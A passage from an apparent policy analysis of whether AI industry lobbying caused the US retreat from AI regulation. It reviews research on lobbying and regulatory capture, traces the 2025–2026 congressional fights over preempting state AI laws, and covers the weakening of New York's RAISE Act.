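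Hall and Deardorff also point out that the evidence for vote-buying is weak. One of the most careful studies found that farm groups had bought votes by raising their donations by only $180 during the debate on a 1985 farm bill, which Hall and Deardorff suggest is too little to buy a vote. Their theory also explains why legislators welcome think tanks that have no money to donate. They offer it as an addition to theories of bargaining and persuasion, which they accept are sometimes right.

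The idea of lobbying as help fits some events before the retreat. Adam Thierer of R Street gave a House committee detailed arguments for a moratorium a month before the committee wrote one. Many of its members probably disliked state AI laws already, so Thierer could have made a difference without changing anyone's mind. Open Philanthropy gave similar help on the safety side by paying for fellows to work in congressional offices.

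If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbying could have affected even officials who already opposed AI rules, by leading them to spend more time on the subject or by giving them a finished draft they would otherwise not have had. Officials often say that they opposed the rules before any lobbyist called, which may be true but does not rule out industry influence. Researchers who look only for changes of opinion will miss this effect. It is also hard to prove, because nobody can observe how hard the same legislator would have worked without help.

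### Why companies pay for small effects

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure how lobbying affects whole policies. It covers 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, when energy companies and their trade groups spent $607.9 million on lobbying.

Kang tracked policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a proposal from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar energy first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. In the data, 5 of the 445 bills passed, while 45 of the 538 policies became law. Researchers who study AI preemption face the same difficulty because its supporters have attached it to several different measures.

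Simply comparing policies with and without lobbying would be misleading. Policies that both sides lobbied on became law 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for those that only supporters lobbied on. Opposition can hardly have helped these policies pass. More likely, companies fight hardest against policies that have a real chance of passing, so heavy lobbying is partly a sign that a policy has better prospects.

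Kang dealt with this by building a model of how companies decide what to spend. In simplified notation, the chance that a policy becomes law is

*P* = (*p* + *S*) / (1 + *S* + *O*)

where *p* is its chance without any lobbying, *S* is the effect of the supporters' spending and *O* is the effect of the opponents' spending. Both effects grow much more slowly than the spending itself. In Kang's estimates, doubling a group's spending increases its effect by only about 22 per cent.

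On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.054 percentage points, and the largest effect in the data was about 0.4 points. The energy groups still earned average returns of 137 to 152 per cent on their lobbying because the policies were worth so much to them.

The coal industry's figures show how this is possible. Kang estimates that the average policy was worth $802 million to the coal group, which spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on.

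- Dividing the cost by the value gives 0.036 per cent.
- If lobbying improves the group's chance of getting its way by 0.036 percentage points, it pays for itself.
- That is about one extra success in every 2,750 attempts.

Congress considered only 538 energy policies in those two years. Lobbying could therefore have been a sensible investment for the coal group even if it changed none of their outcomes.

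The same reasoning applies to AI. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. If it had spent all of that fighting a single bill that would cost it $1 billion, the lobbying would have paid for itself by cutting the bill's chance of passing from 20 per cent to 19.7 per cent. No outsider could detect such a change. Record spending on lobbying is therefore weak evidence that lobbying works well, because companies with this much at stake would spend the money even for a tiny effect.

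Kang's estimates rely on strong assumptions. Lobbying disclosures do not show how much a company spent on each policy, so Kang inferred this by assuming that companies keep lobbying until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of benefit. In the model, earlier dollars have more effect than later ones, so the average dollar must bring in more than a dollar. The finding that lobbying is profitable on average therefore depends heavily on the assumption that companies spend rationally, and the study cannot show that energy companies were right to think that lobbying works.

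The results also apply only to policies already introduced in Congress. Kang warns that banning lobbying might still change a great deal, because lobbyists help decide which proposals get that far, and their presence may stop some from ever appearing. For AI, this could be the most important kind of influence, but data like these would not include a safety bill that nobody introduced.

### Two predictions

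This research suggests that two patterns should appear in AI policy if industry pressure matters. Failing to find them would count against the theory that lobbying caused the retreat, but finding them would not prove it.

**AI companies should find it easier to block new laws than to get their own passed.** Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly selected policy issues from 1999 to 2002 and interviewed the main advocates on each. According to Kang's summary of their 2009 study, lobbying generally had very little effect. Groups with more resources did somewhat better when defending existing policy.

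Opponents of a bill have an advantage because it must get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president's desk, and they need to stop it only once. In an invented example, a bill faces six stages and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, so its overall chance is 26 per cent. If supporters make one stage certain, that chance rises to 33 per cent, but if opponents block one stage, it falls to zero. Opponents can also argue that a new law's effects are uncertain, which is an easy argument to make about AI.

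Kang's estimates support the same conclusion. The table shows the largest change a group could make to a policy's chance of becoming law if no other group lobbied on it.

| Spending | Increase if the group supports the policy (percentage points) | Decrease if the group opposes it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | 0.40 |
| $3 million | 0.050 | 1.19 |

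Opposition appears to be more than 20 times as effective as support, but this ratio is unreliable. The margin of error for the effect of $3 million of opposition includes zero. The columns also use different baselines, because support has its greatest effect on a policy with no chance of passing and opposition on one that is certain to pass. When Kang used a different formula for the effect of lobbying, the gap disappeared. The argument about the number of stages is more convincing than these figures.

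Industry should therefore do better at stopping state bills on frontier models than at persuading Congress to override state laws, because preemption requires a new federal law. The prediction barely applies to executive orders, which need only the president's signature.

Most bills fail anyway, so a fair test has to look for bills that seemed likely to pass until the industry opposed them. It should also count bills that passed in a weaker form, because an opponent who cannot stop a bill may still get it rewritten.

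**AI companies should lose influence over policy as voters pay more attention.** The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the best-known case that business influence works this way in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares fights over company takeovers and executive pay in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject was technical and voters ignored it, because officials relied on their expertise and journalists had little reason to investigate. When voters began to pay attention, politicians had more to gain from opposing business, and the managers' advantage shrank.

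The other studies suggest why this might happen. Stigler expected informed voters to reject the oil quotas, so an industry that benefits from such a policy has reason to worry when the public learns about it. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that party and constituency explain legislators' votes far better than donations do, and constituents can have more influence on an issue when they know about it. But public attention should hurt an industry only if voters disagree with it. If most Americans wanted lighter AI rules, attention would help the AI companies.

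AI policy allows a comparison between issues of different salience. Parents understand the danger of a chatbot that harms a child, but few voters could explain what an audit of a frontier model involves. If Culpepper is right, the industry should have more success against rules on frontier models than against rules on child safety, and its success against frontier model rules should decline as the public learns more about these models.

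A serious AI incident can draw voters' attention and also persuade officials directly that AI is dangerous. If the government then adopts stricter rules, it will be hard to tell which was the cause. The prediction is easiest to test when attention rises for a reason unrelated to any incident, such as a super PAC's attack on a well-known candidate.

### Do the industry's ideas shape the AI debate?

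AI policy experts were already worried about industry influence before the retreat began. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people from universities, government and civil society. They sorted the ways an industry can influence policy into 15 types and counted how many interviewees mentioned each.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss and how they think about them. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and 9 mentioned companies' control over what officials know. The experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. The study also listed poor federal rules that override state laws as a possible form of capture, a year before Congress debated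 the moratorium.

The interviews are therefore useful as a record of what experts expected, but they cannot show that the experts were right. The counts measure how often a subject came up, not how often companies used a method or whether it worked, and the 17 interviewees, who study AI policy, may share sources and assumptions. Wei and colleagues define a policy that benefits the industry as capture only if it harms the public interest and the industry's influence helped to produce it.

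Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for agenda-setting in public debate by examining about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies need freedom to develop it in line with national values.

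William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had already said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back. Senator Chris Coons also raised the danger of Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, while Leach's main example of an industry witness warning against China's approach comes from the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies earlier, or both groups may have picked them up from the same newspapers. The hearings show that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but they don't show who influenced whom.

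Witnesses from outside the industry held some of the same views. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed a call to pause AI development, told the senators that advanced AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. A person can believe in the technology's benefits without favoring light regulation, and that belief can even be a reason to take its dangers seriously.

Leach's figures for who testified at the hearings are also inconsistent. Leach says that 21 people testified, but later counts industry representatives as ten of 16 participants. The industry's share of the witnesses was therefore between just under half and just over 60 per cent. Either figure shows good access, but a subcommittee that wants to regulate AI companies has its own reasons to question them.

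Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied a wider range of methods. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, political donations, hype about new technology, and officials taking jobs in industry. Two researchers searched each of 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and attempts to get around existing laws. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

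Most of the 249 instances would not meet the definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use. Lobbying counts as an instance even if officials ignored it, and so does a company's complaint that a rule is unfair. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or how these methods affect regulation. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency. The evidence in the articles could justify concern, but it can't show how often the industry got the policies it wanted.

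The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. Twenty-five came from a collection built by researchers interested in capture, and 40 per cent of those mentioned lobbying. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters stories, and only 3 per cent of those mentioned it. The Reuters articles are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, but lobbying often happens in private, so neither figure shows how common it is.

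The 27 categories were hard to apply consistently. Before discussing their disagreements, the two researchers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then agreed on final labels, which corrects simple mistakes, but another team might still reach a different total.

The Reuters articles from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods. This could mean industry pressure increased as the retreat began, but the 2025 sample has only 33 articles, all from around the Paris AI summit, where many companies and governments were discussing regulation. The sample also ends in March 2025, before most of the decisions researchers would want to explain.

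### Do companies overwhelm officials with information?

AI companies know more about their models than officials do. The theory of information capture holds that companies use this advantage to gain control of regulation by sending agencies more technical material than anyone else can check or answer. Nine of the experts in the 2024 interviews worried about a related problem, that companies could choose which facts officials saw.

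In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this idea on the written comments that US agencies often request before they adopt a rule or publish guidance. They collected the responses to 40 such requests about AI from ten agencies, then removed short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used AI models to find and classify the sources that each comment cited.

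Businesses sent more of the comments than any other group but cited relatively little evidence. Comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. This suggests that companies were not trying to win by overwhelming agencies with research.

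Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made 55 per cent of these self-citations, but only ten of them were businesses, and 13 were civil society organisations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture.

The word "alone" matters because companies can also give officials information in meetings, hearings and the press. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, since a company that describes its own safety tests may tell an agency a great deal without citing anything, though the agency may find this harder to check than published papers. The study also left out reports that commenters attached as supplements, although few submissions had extra attachments.

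Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, and more than twice as many government sources. Companies may leave the detailed legal arguments to their associations, so judging the industry only by individual companies' comments would understate the evidence it supplies.

More importantly, Tran and colleagues do not know whether the comments changed anything, because many of the requests have not yet led to a final rule that could be compared with what companies asked for. Research on other subjects is mixed. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that business comments had special influence, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses influenced final rules more than other groups did. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that agencies left the binding text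 unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

Even if research settled whether comments change policy, that would explain only a small part of the retreat, because the president does not have to ask for comments before signing an executive order, and state legislators and members of Congress do not use the comment process to write bills.

### Which state AI bills pass?

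State bills should be a good place to look for effects on policy, because there are hundreds of them and states differ in many ways. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, covers 386 bills, with data to October 2025. Thierer counted well over twice as many AI bills in the first three months of 2025 alone, so the two counts must use very different definitions of an AI bill.

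Bills on how governments manage their own operations were the most likely to pass, with 44 of 114 (39 per cent) becoming law. Only 15.5 per cent of bills on transparency and trust had passed, and 80 per cent were still under consideration. This difference is what one would expect if companies resist rules that apply to them, but it could also appear without lobbying, because legislators find it easier to agree on how to run their own agencies than on what private companies must disclose.

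Denford and colleagues then looked for combinations of conditions that states with similar results shared. The six conditions were income, success in reducing poverty, the skills of the workforce, the strength of local business, the governor's party and the way the state usually votes. This is the only one of these AI studies that looks at legislative results, but it cannot show whether the industry's efforts affected which bills passed, because none of the conditions measures lobbying or political donations.

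Rich states that lean Democratic often failed to pass their AI bills, although their voters might be expected to favour regulation. Denford and colleagues suggest that powerful technology companies in these states persuade legislators to slow the bills down, but they describe this as speculation. These states also introduce more bills, and more ambitious ones, so more would fail even if no company objected.

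Denford and colleagues also found that states with strong business communities had fewer failed AI bills, which appears to contradict the theory. They think companies there may help legislators write better laws. However, they count a bill as failed only if it is formally dead, and Democratic states with strong business communities tended to have many bills still pending. For a company that wants no new rules, a bill that never reaches a vote is as good as a defeated one and attracts much less attention.

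## Why has Congress not overridden state AI laws?

Congress has not overridden state AI laws because supporters of preemption have never found a version that could pass both chambers. In 2025 they offered the states little in return for giving up their powers, and enough Republicans objected to stop them. In 2026 they offered safeguards, but industry groups disliked some of these, and safety groups and unions still thought it was a bad deal. Most of the large AI companies therefore did not get what they most wanted from Congress, even though the president wanted it too.

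### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Brett Guthrie, wrote the moratorium into the budget bill in May 2025, a month after Adam Thierer of R Street described the idea to its members. The House passed the bill later that month. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that states could have kept laws seen as "facilitating" AI. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

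Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Lobbyists for Amazon and Google also pressed the Senate to adopt it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted it too, and Marc Andreessen promoted it on social media. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, begged Republicans not to drop it.

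Most companies let trade associations do the public lobbying, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium, as did INCOMPAS, a technology association run by former congressman Chip Pickering. A company's lobbying total may leave out what an association spends on its behalf, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the fall in Meta's and Nvidia's own spending that quarter.

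The administration also supported the moratorium. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick campaigned for it online, and David Sacks called it the "correct small government position". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, praised the idea in public and in private, although a spokesperson said his office had "not been involved" in talks about the bill.

Bloomberg Government described this as "AI titans" successfully persuading the administration and Republican leaders. The companies clearly asked for the moratorium and their allies in government backed it, but it is less clear that anyone needed persuading. Sacks and Kratsios may have wanted it anyway, in which case the industry's practical help probably mattered more than its persuasion.

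### Why it was tied to broadband money

Republicans passed the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that aren't mainly about the budget from reconciliation bills, so a plain ban on state AI laws was clearly open to challenge.

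Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got round the rule by making the moratorium a condition of federal funding. A state that wanted a share of additional money from BEAD, a federal programme that subsidises high-speed internet, would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

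The moratorium's remaining force depended on how much money states would lose by refusing it. The new funding came to $500 million, an average of $10 million per state, and California could easily have given up $10 million to keep its laws. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reports that Democrats argued the wording also put the programme's existing $42.5 billion at risk, which Cruz denied. Few states could have afforded to refuse if the Democrats were right. If Cruz was right, the Senate version was close to voluntary, and the industry would have gained much less from it than from the House version.

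### The deal that collapsed

Cruz most needed to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from unauthorised AI imitations, and Blackburn had worked for years on children's online safety. In late June they agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt some state laws.

The exemptions covered "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child safety, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But an exempt law could deal with AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", a condition quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason. LawAI, the legal research group, warned that this wording would cause more lawsuits and uncertainty. For example, if a state required chatbots to check users' ages to protect children, an AI company could still argue in court that the checks were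 too burdensome. Until a judge decided, the state might have to stop enforcing the law or risk losing its broadband money.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the night of 30 June, citing "problems with the language", and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 the next morning. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

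Preemption had more support in the Senate than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz and other senators who would have voted for the moratorium the day before voted to remove it, because once the deal was dead they had nothing to gain by defending it. Before then, the vote would have been much closer. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove the moratorium, they would have needed four Republicans. They could expect three: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had promised to help strip it out, and Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the amendment. The fourth might have come from Rick Scott of Florida, who had said that states should be free to innovate, or Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who had objected that ten years "might be a little long", though the deal partly addressed that complaint.

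Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. "Easily" is doubtful on these numbers, but it might well have passed. Despite the lopsided final count, the deal came within a few votes of becoming law, so its failure is poor evidence that the industry had no influence.

### Who defeated it

Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed Cruz's proposal. The governors probably mattered most, because it is much harder for a Republican senator to ignore a governor of the same party and state than to ignore Democrats and technology critics. Whatever these officials thought of AI, they also had reason to object because the moratorium would have taken away powers they were using and given them no federal law to rely on.

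Populist and socially conservative Republicans supplied the votes to block the moratorium on state AI laws. They saw it as a gift to companies they already distrusted, and the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, said it would stop states from protecting their citizens. Child-safety advocates gave them an argument that voters could easily understand. Blackburn also had Nashville's music business to consider, so the fight was partly between industries.

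The budget bill's deadline and the Republicans' narrow Senate majority helped the moratorium's opponents. Trump wanted to sign the bill by 4 July, and with every Democrat against it, Republicans could lose no more than three of their own senators. They lost three, and Vice President JD Vance had to break a 50–50 tie. With so narrow a margin, Republican leaders had little reason to risk the president's tax cuts for AI preemption. The moratorium's supporters seem to have underestimated this risk. A week before the vote, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which Bloomberg Government calls "tech-backed", said that the provision was not even among the bill's ten most controversial.

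Guthrie promised after the vote to keep working for preemption. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology clients, had already predicted that some version of the moratorium would become "a mainstay" of serious AI bills, and he was right for more than a year.

### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to pass preemption, this time as part of the defence bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year. The Byrd Rule, which restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain, does not apply to it, so Republicans would not have needed to disguise preemption as a condition on broadband money. But unlike a reconciliation bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from the Democratic side.

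Republicans dropped the measure from the defense bill even though Trump had demanded it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, credited a coalition of state legislators, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. The group has an interest in crediting its own side, but members of the president's party also objected, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The group's president, Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First, so some of the same people were opposing preemption in Congress and opposing Leading the Future in elections.

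The same article reports that Trump had a draft order against state AI laws ready before the defence bill failed. Republicans in Congress had asked him to hold it back while they looked for a bill to which they could attach a moratorium. Trump signed an order on 11 December. The order was therefore largely a substitute for a law Congress would not pass.

### What the December order could do

The order used several methods to put pressure on the states, each of which depended on someone other than the president.

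The order's task force in the Justice Department can sue states, but courts will strike down a state law only on legal grounds, such as a conflict with federal law or an excessive burden on trade between states. Congress had passed no general AI law for state laws to conflict with. The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but by September 2026 it had not brought the challenges the order threatened, according to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.

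The order also revived the idea of withholding broadband money. Congress decides the conditions on federal spending, and in July the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a very similar condition. A state that lost funding could cite that vote against the administration in court. But the order directs action only as far as the law allows, so it is hard to predict how much money was ever at risk.

The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws. These independent agencies can use only the powers that Congress has given them.

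The order still had some effect. PYMNTS reports that it initially discouraged state legislatures from acting, because legislators could not know in December whether the lawsuits and funding cuts would come. As months passed without them, legislators came to see the order as ineffective. The industry gained some delay but no lasting protection. Nobody has counted the bills that states shelved in those months, so it is impossible to say how much the delay helped the industry.

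### The price goes up in 2026

Trump and Cruz kept asking for preemption, but Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* pointed out that there was still no federal AI law to replace the state ones. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for where Congress should and should not act. It covered seven priorities, starting with the protection of children, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

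The same month, Blackburn released a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes it as limiting state rules on AI development while leaving states some of their consumer protection powers. The bill also covered liability, model evaluation and the safety of young people. Manatt thought it unlikely to advance as written, but it is evidence that Blackburn, who sank the moratorium in the 2025 vote, was willing to override state laws if the federal government offered enough in return.

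The first bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, came in June. The draft, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had three Republican and three Democratic backers. It would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but still allowed them to regulate how people and companies use AI. A state could have banned landlords from using a discriminatory screening program, for example, but could not have told a developer how to train the model behind it. Many state laws regulate both development and use, so the Future of Privacy Forum expected courts to have trouble separating the two.

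The bill would have curtailed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois the most. Trahan's office wrote in an accompanying document that the draft would "federalize" them, but Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalizing and preempting them. In exchange, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire a licensed outside body every six months to check whether they were complying and whether their precautions were adequate. They would also have had to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

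The draft drew broad opposition. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a ceiling on state rules instead of a floor. The group had run advertisements in Trahan's state, Massachusetts, before the draft appeared. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft "a hard no". Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

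Part of the industry disliked the draft for the opposite reason. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could put trade secrets at risk. The sponsors had offered far more federal regulation in exchange for preemption than was offered in 2025, but it was too much for NetChoice and still too little for most of the people who had defeated the moratorium.

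Obernolte and Trahan responded seven weeks later, on 23 July, by introducing the FRONTIER Act, which had narrower preemption and stronger rules on audits and incident reports. It would also create a senior post in the Commerce Department to receive those reports. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had thought the June draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better". Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, but Bullock and Calvin had criticised the sponsors' work before, so their change of mind is informative. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, still wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

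In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws. It would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, bases this on a Reuters report whose sources included two Senate aides and a lobbyist involved in the talks. The senators had not published a text, so outsiders could not tell how many state laws they meant to override. They also still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

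Cruz's part in this shows how much the proposed deal had changed. Fifteen months earlier, he had offered states a small share of broadband funding to stop enforcing their AI laws, without any federal safety rules.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | What it offered in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn deal | AI laws in states that took the new money, for five years | $500 million for broadband, with exemptions for child safety and some other laws |
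| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Audits, incident reports and fines |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Fewer than the June draft | Stronger audits and reporting, with emergency powers |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiations | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | A duty of care and power to block models |
| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | None | Federal rules on top of state ones |

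Cruz conceded the exemptions of June 2025 because the moratorium was short of votes, a year before the AI incidents that alarmed Congress in the summer of 2026. The later concessions had several overlapping causes. Opponents had shown that they could stop a bill, the incidents made stronger rules seem more urgent, an election was coming, and public opinion had moved. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a start-up lobby group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, told Politico that legislators became more interested in AI rules "as the polling got more negative". Kudon had no obvious reason to exaggerate the other side's strength, and his remark fits the theory that business loses influence on issues that voters notice.

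None of these offers became law before the election. Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying child safety legislation should come first. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the next recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

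### After the Democrats won Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and the first major proposal after their victory did not include preemption of state laws. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety plans and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy praised the room it leaves for Utah's own safeguards.

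For companies that complain about conflicting state laws, a federal law that left those laws in place would be worse than none, because it would add another set of rules without removing any. They can still hope for a presidential veto, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the need to survive a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Democrats can likewise block preemption, since no bill can reach Trump's desk without them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible. Any such standard would probably have to combine some preemption with real duties for developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, but either side can still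 block a bill rather than accept less than it wants.

### Did the industry lose?

In July 2025 and again in the defence bill, Congress refused the AI companies' request to override state AI laws, and it did not override them in 2026 either. Meanwhile, three states enacted frontier AI laws. The defeats in Congress fit the prediction that companies would find it harder to get laws passed than to block them.

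AI companies lost the fight over preemption but may still have gained from it, because Congress spent much of 2025 arguing about whether to stop the states instead of writing federal rules for frontier developers. The effect was probably small, since Congress had also failed to pass a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, when it had no moratorium to debate. The dispute also led to the strongest federal safety bill so far, because its sponsors needed something to trade for the states' powers.

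Industry pressure was only one reason the 2026 bills did not pass. NetChoice opposed the audits, while safety groups, unions and conservative defenders of the states opposed the accompanying preemption of state laws. Some companies may have preferred no federal law to the one on offer. The opponents of preemption preferred state laws to a weak federal replacement, so they also helped leave the country without a binding federal standard.

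The industry had more success with the executive branch. In June 2025, Bloomberg Government predicted that the companies' influence was likely to shape Trump's executive actions even if the moratorium failed. An executive order doesn't need Senate votes, and the governors and attorneys general who had lobbied Republican senators had no comparable influence over Trump. The industry's support probably helped bring about the December order, but Trump and Sacks wanted one themselves, and no public record shows that they would have dropped the idea without industry support.

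But an order gave the companies much less than a law would have. It left every state law in force, and by September 2026 technology lobbyists had largely stopped trying to prevent state rules and were asking for consistent ones. OpenAI proposed that states align around a common safety standard, which it called "reverse federalism". Relying on the president was also risky, as became obvious in June 2026, when the same administration used export controls against Anthropic's models without a new law from Congress.

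## Where were AI rules weakened after industry pressure?

New York, Colorado and the European Union each weakened or delayed an AI law after companies asked for changes. The evidence that industry pressure made a difference is strongest in New York, where the final text closely follows what technology groups requested. In Colorado and the EU, officials had strong reasons of their own to change the laws. These cases cannot show how often industry pressure fails, because the rules got weaker in all three places.

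### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to make frontier developers plan for disasters and report warning signs. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was the strictest. It required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 5 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and later violations up to 15 per cent.

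In a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress objected to the audits and the way fines would be set. Legislators removed the audits and the employee protections before passing the bill in June 2025, and capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The letter may not have caused these changes. Bores had also shared drafts with the main AI companies, and some gave detailed comments, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

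The New York State Senate's text of the bill passed in June contains neither the audits nor the employee protections, so some accounts are wrong to attribute these early cuts to the governor. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, lists both among the things that a later amendment removed.

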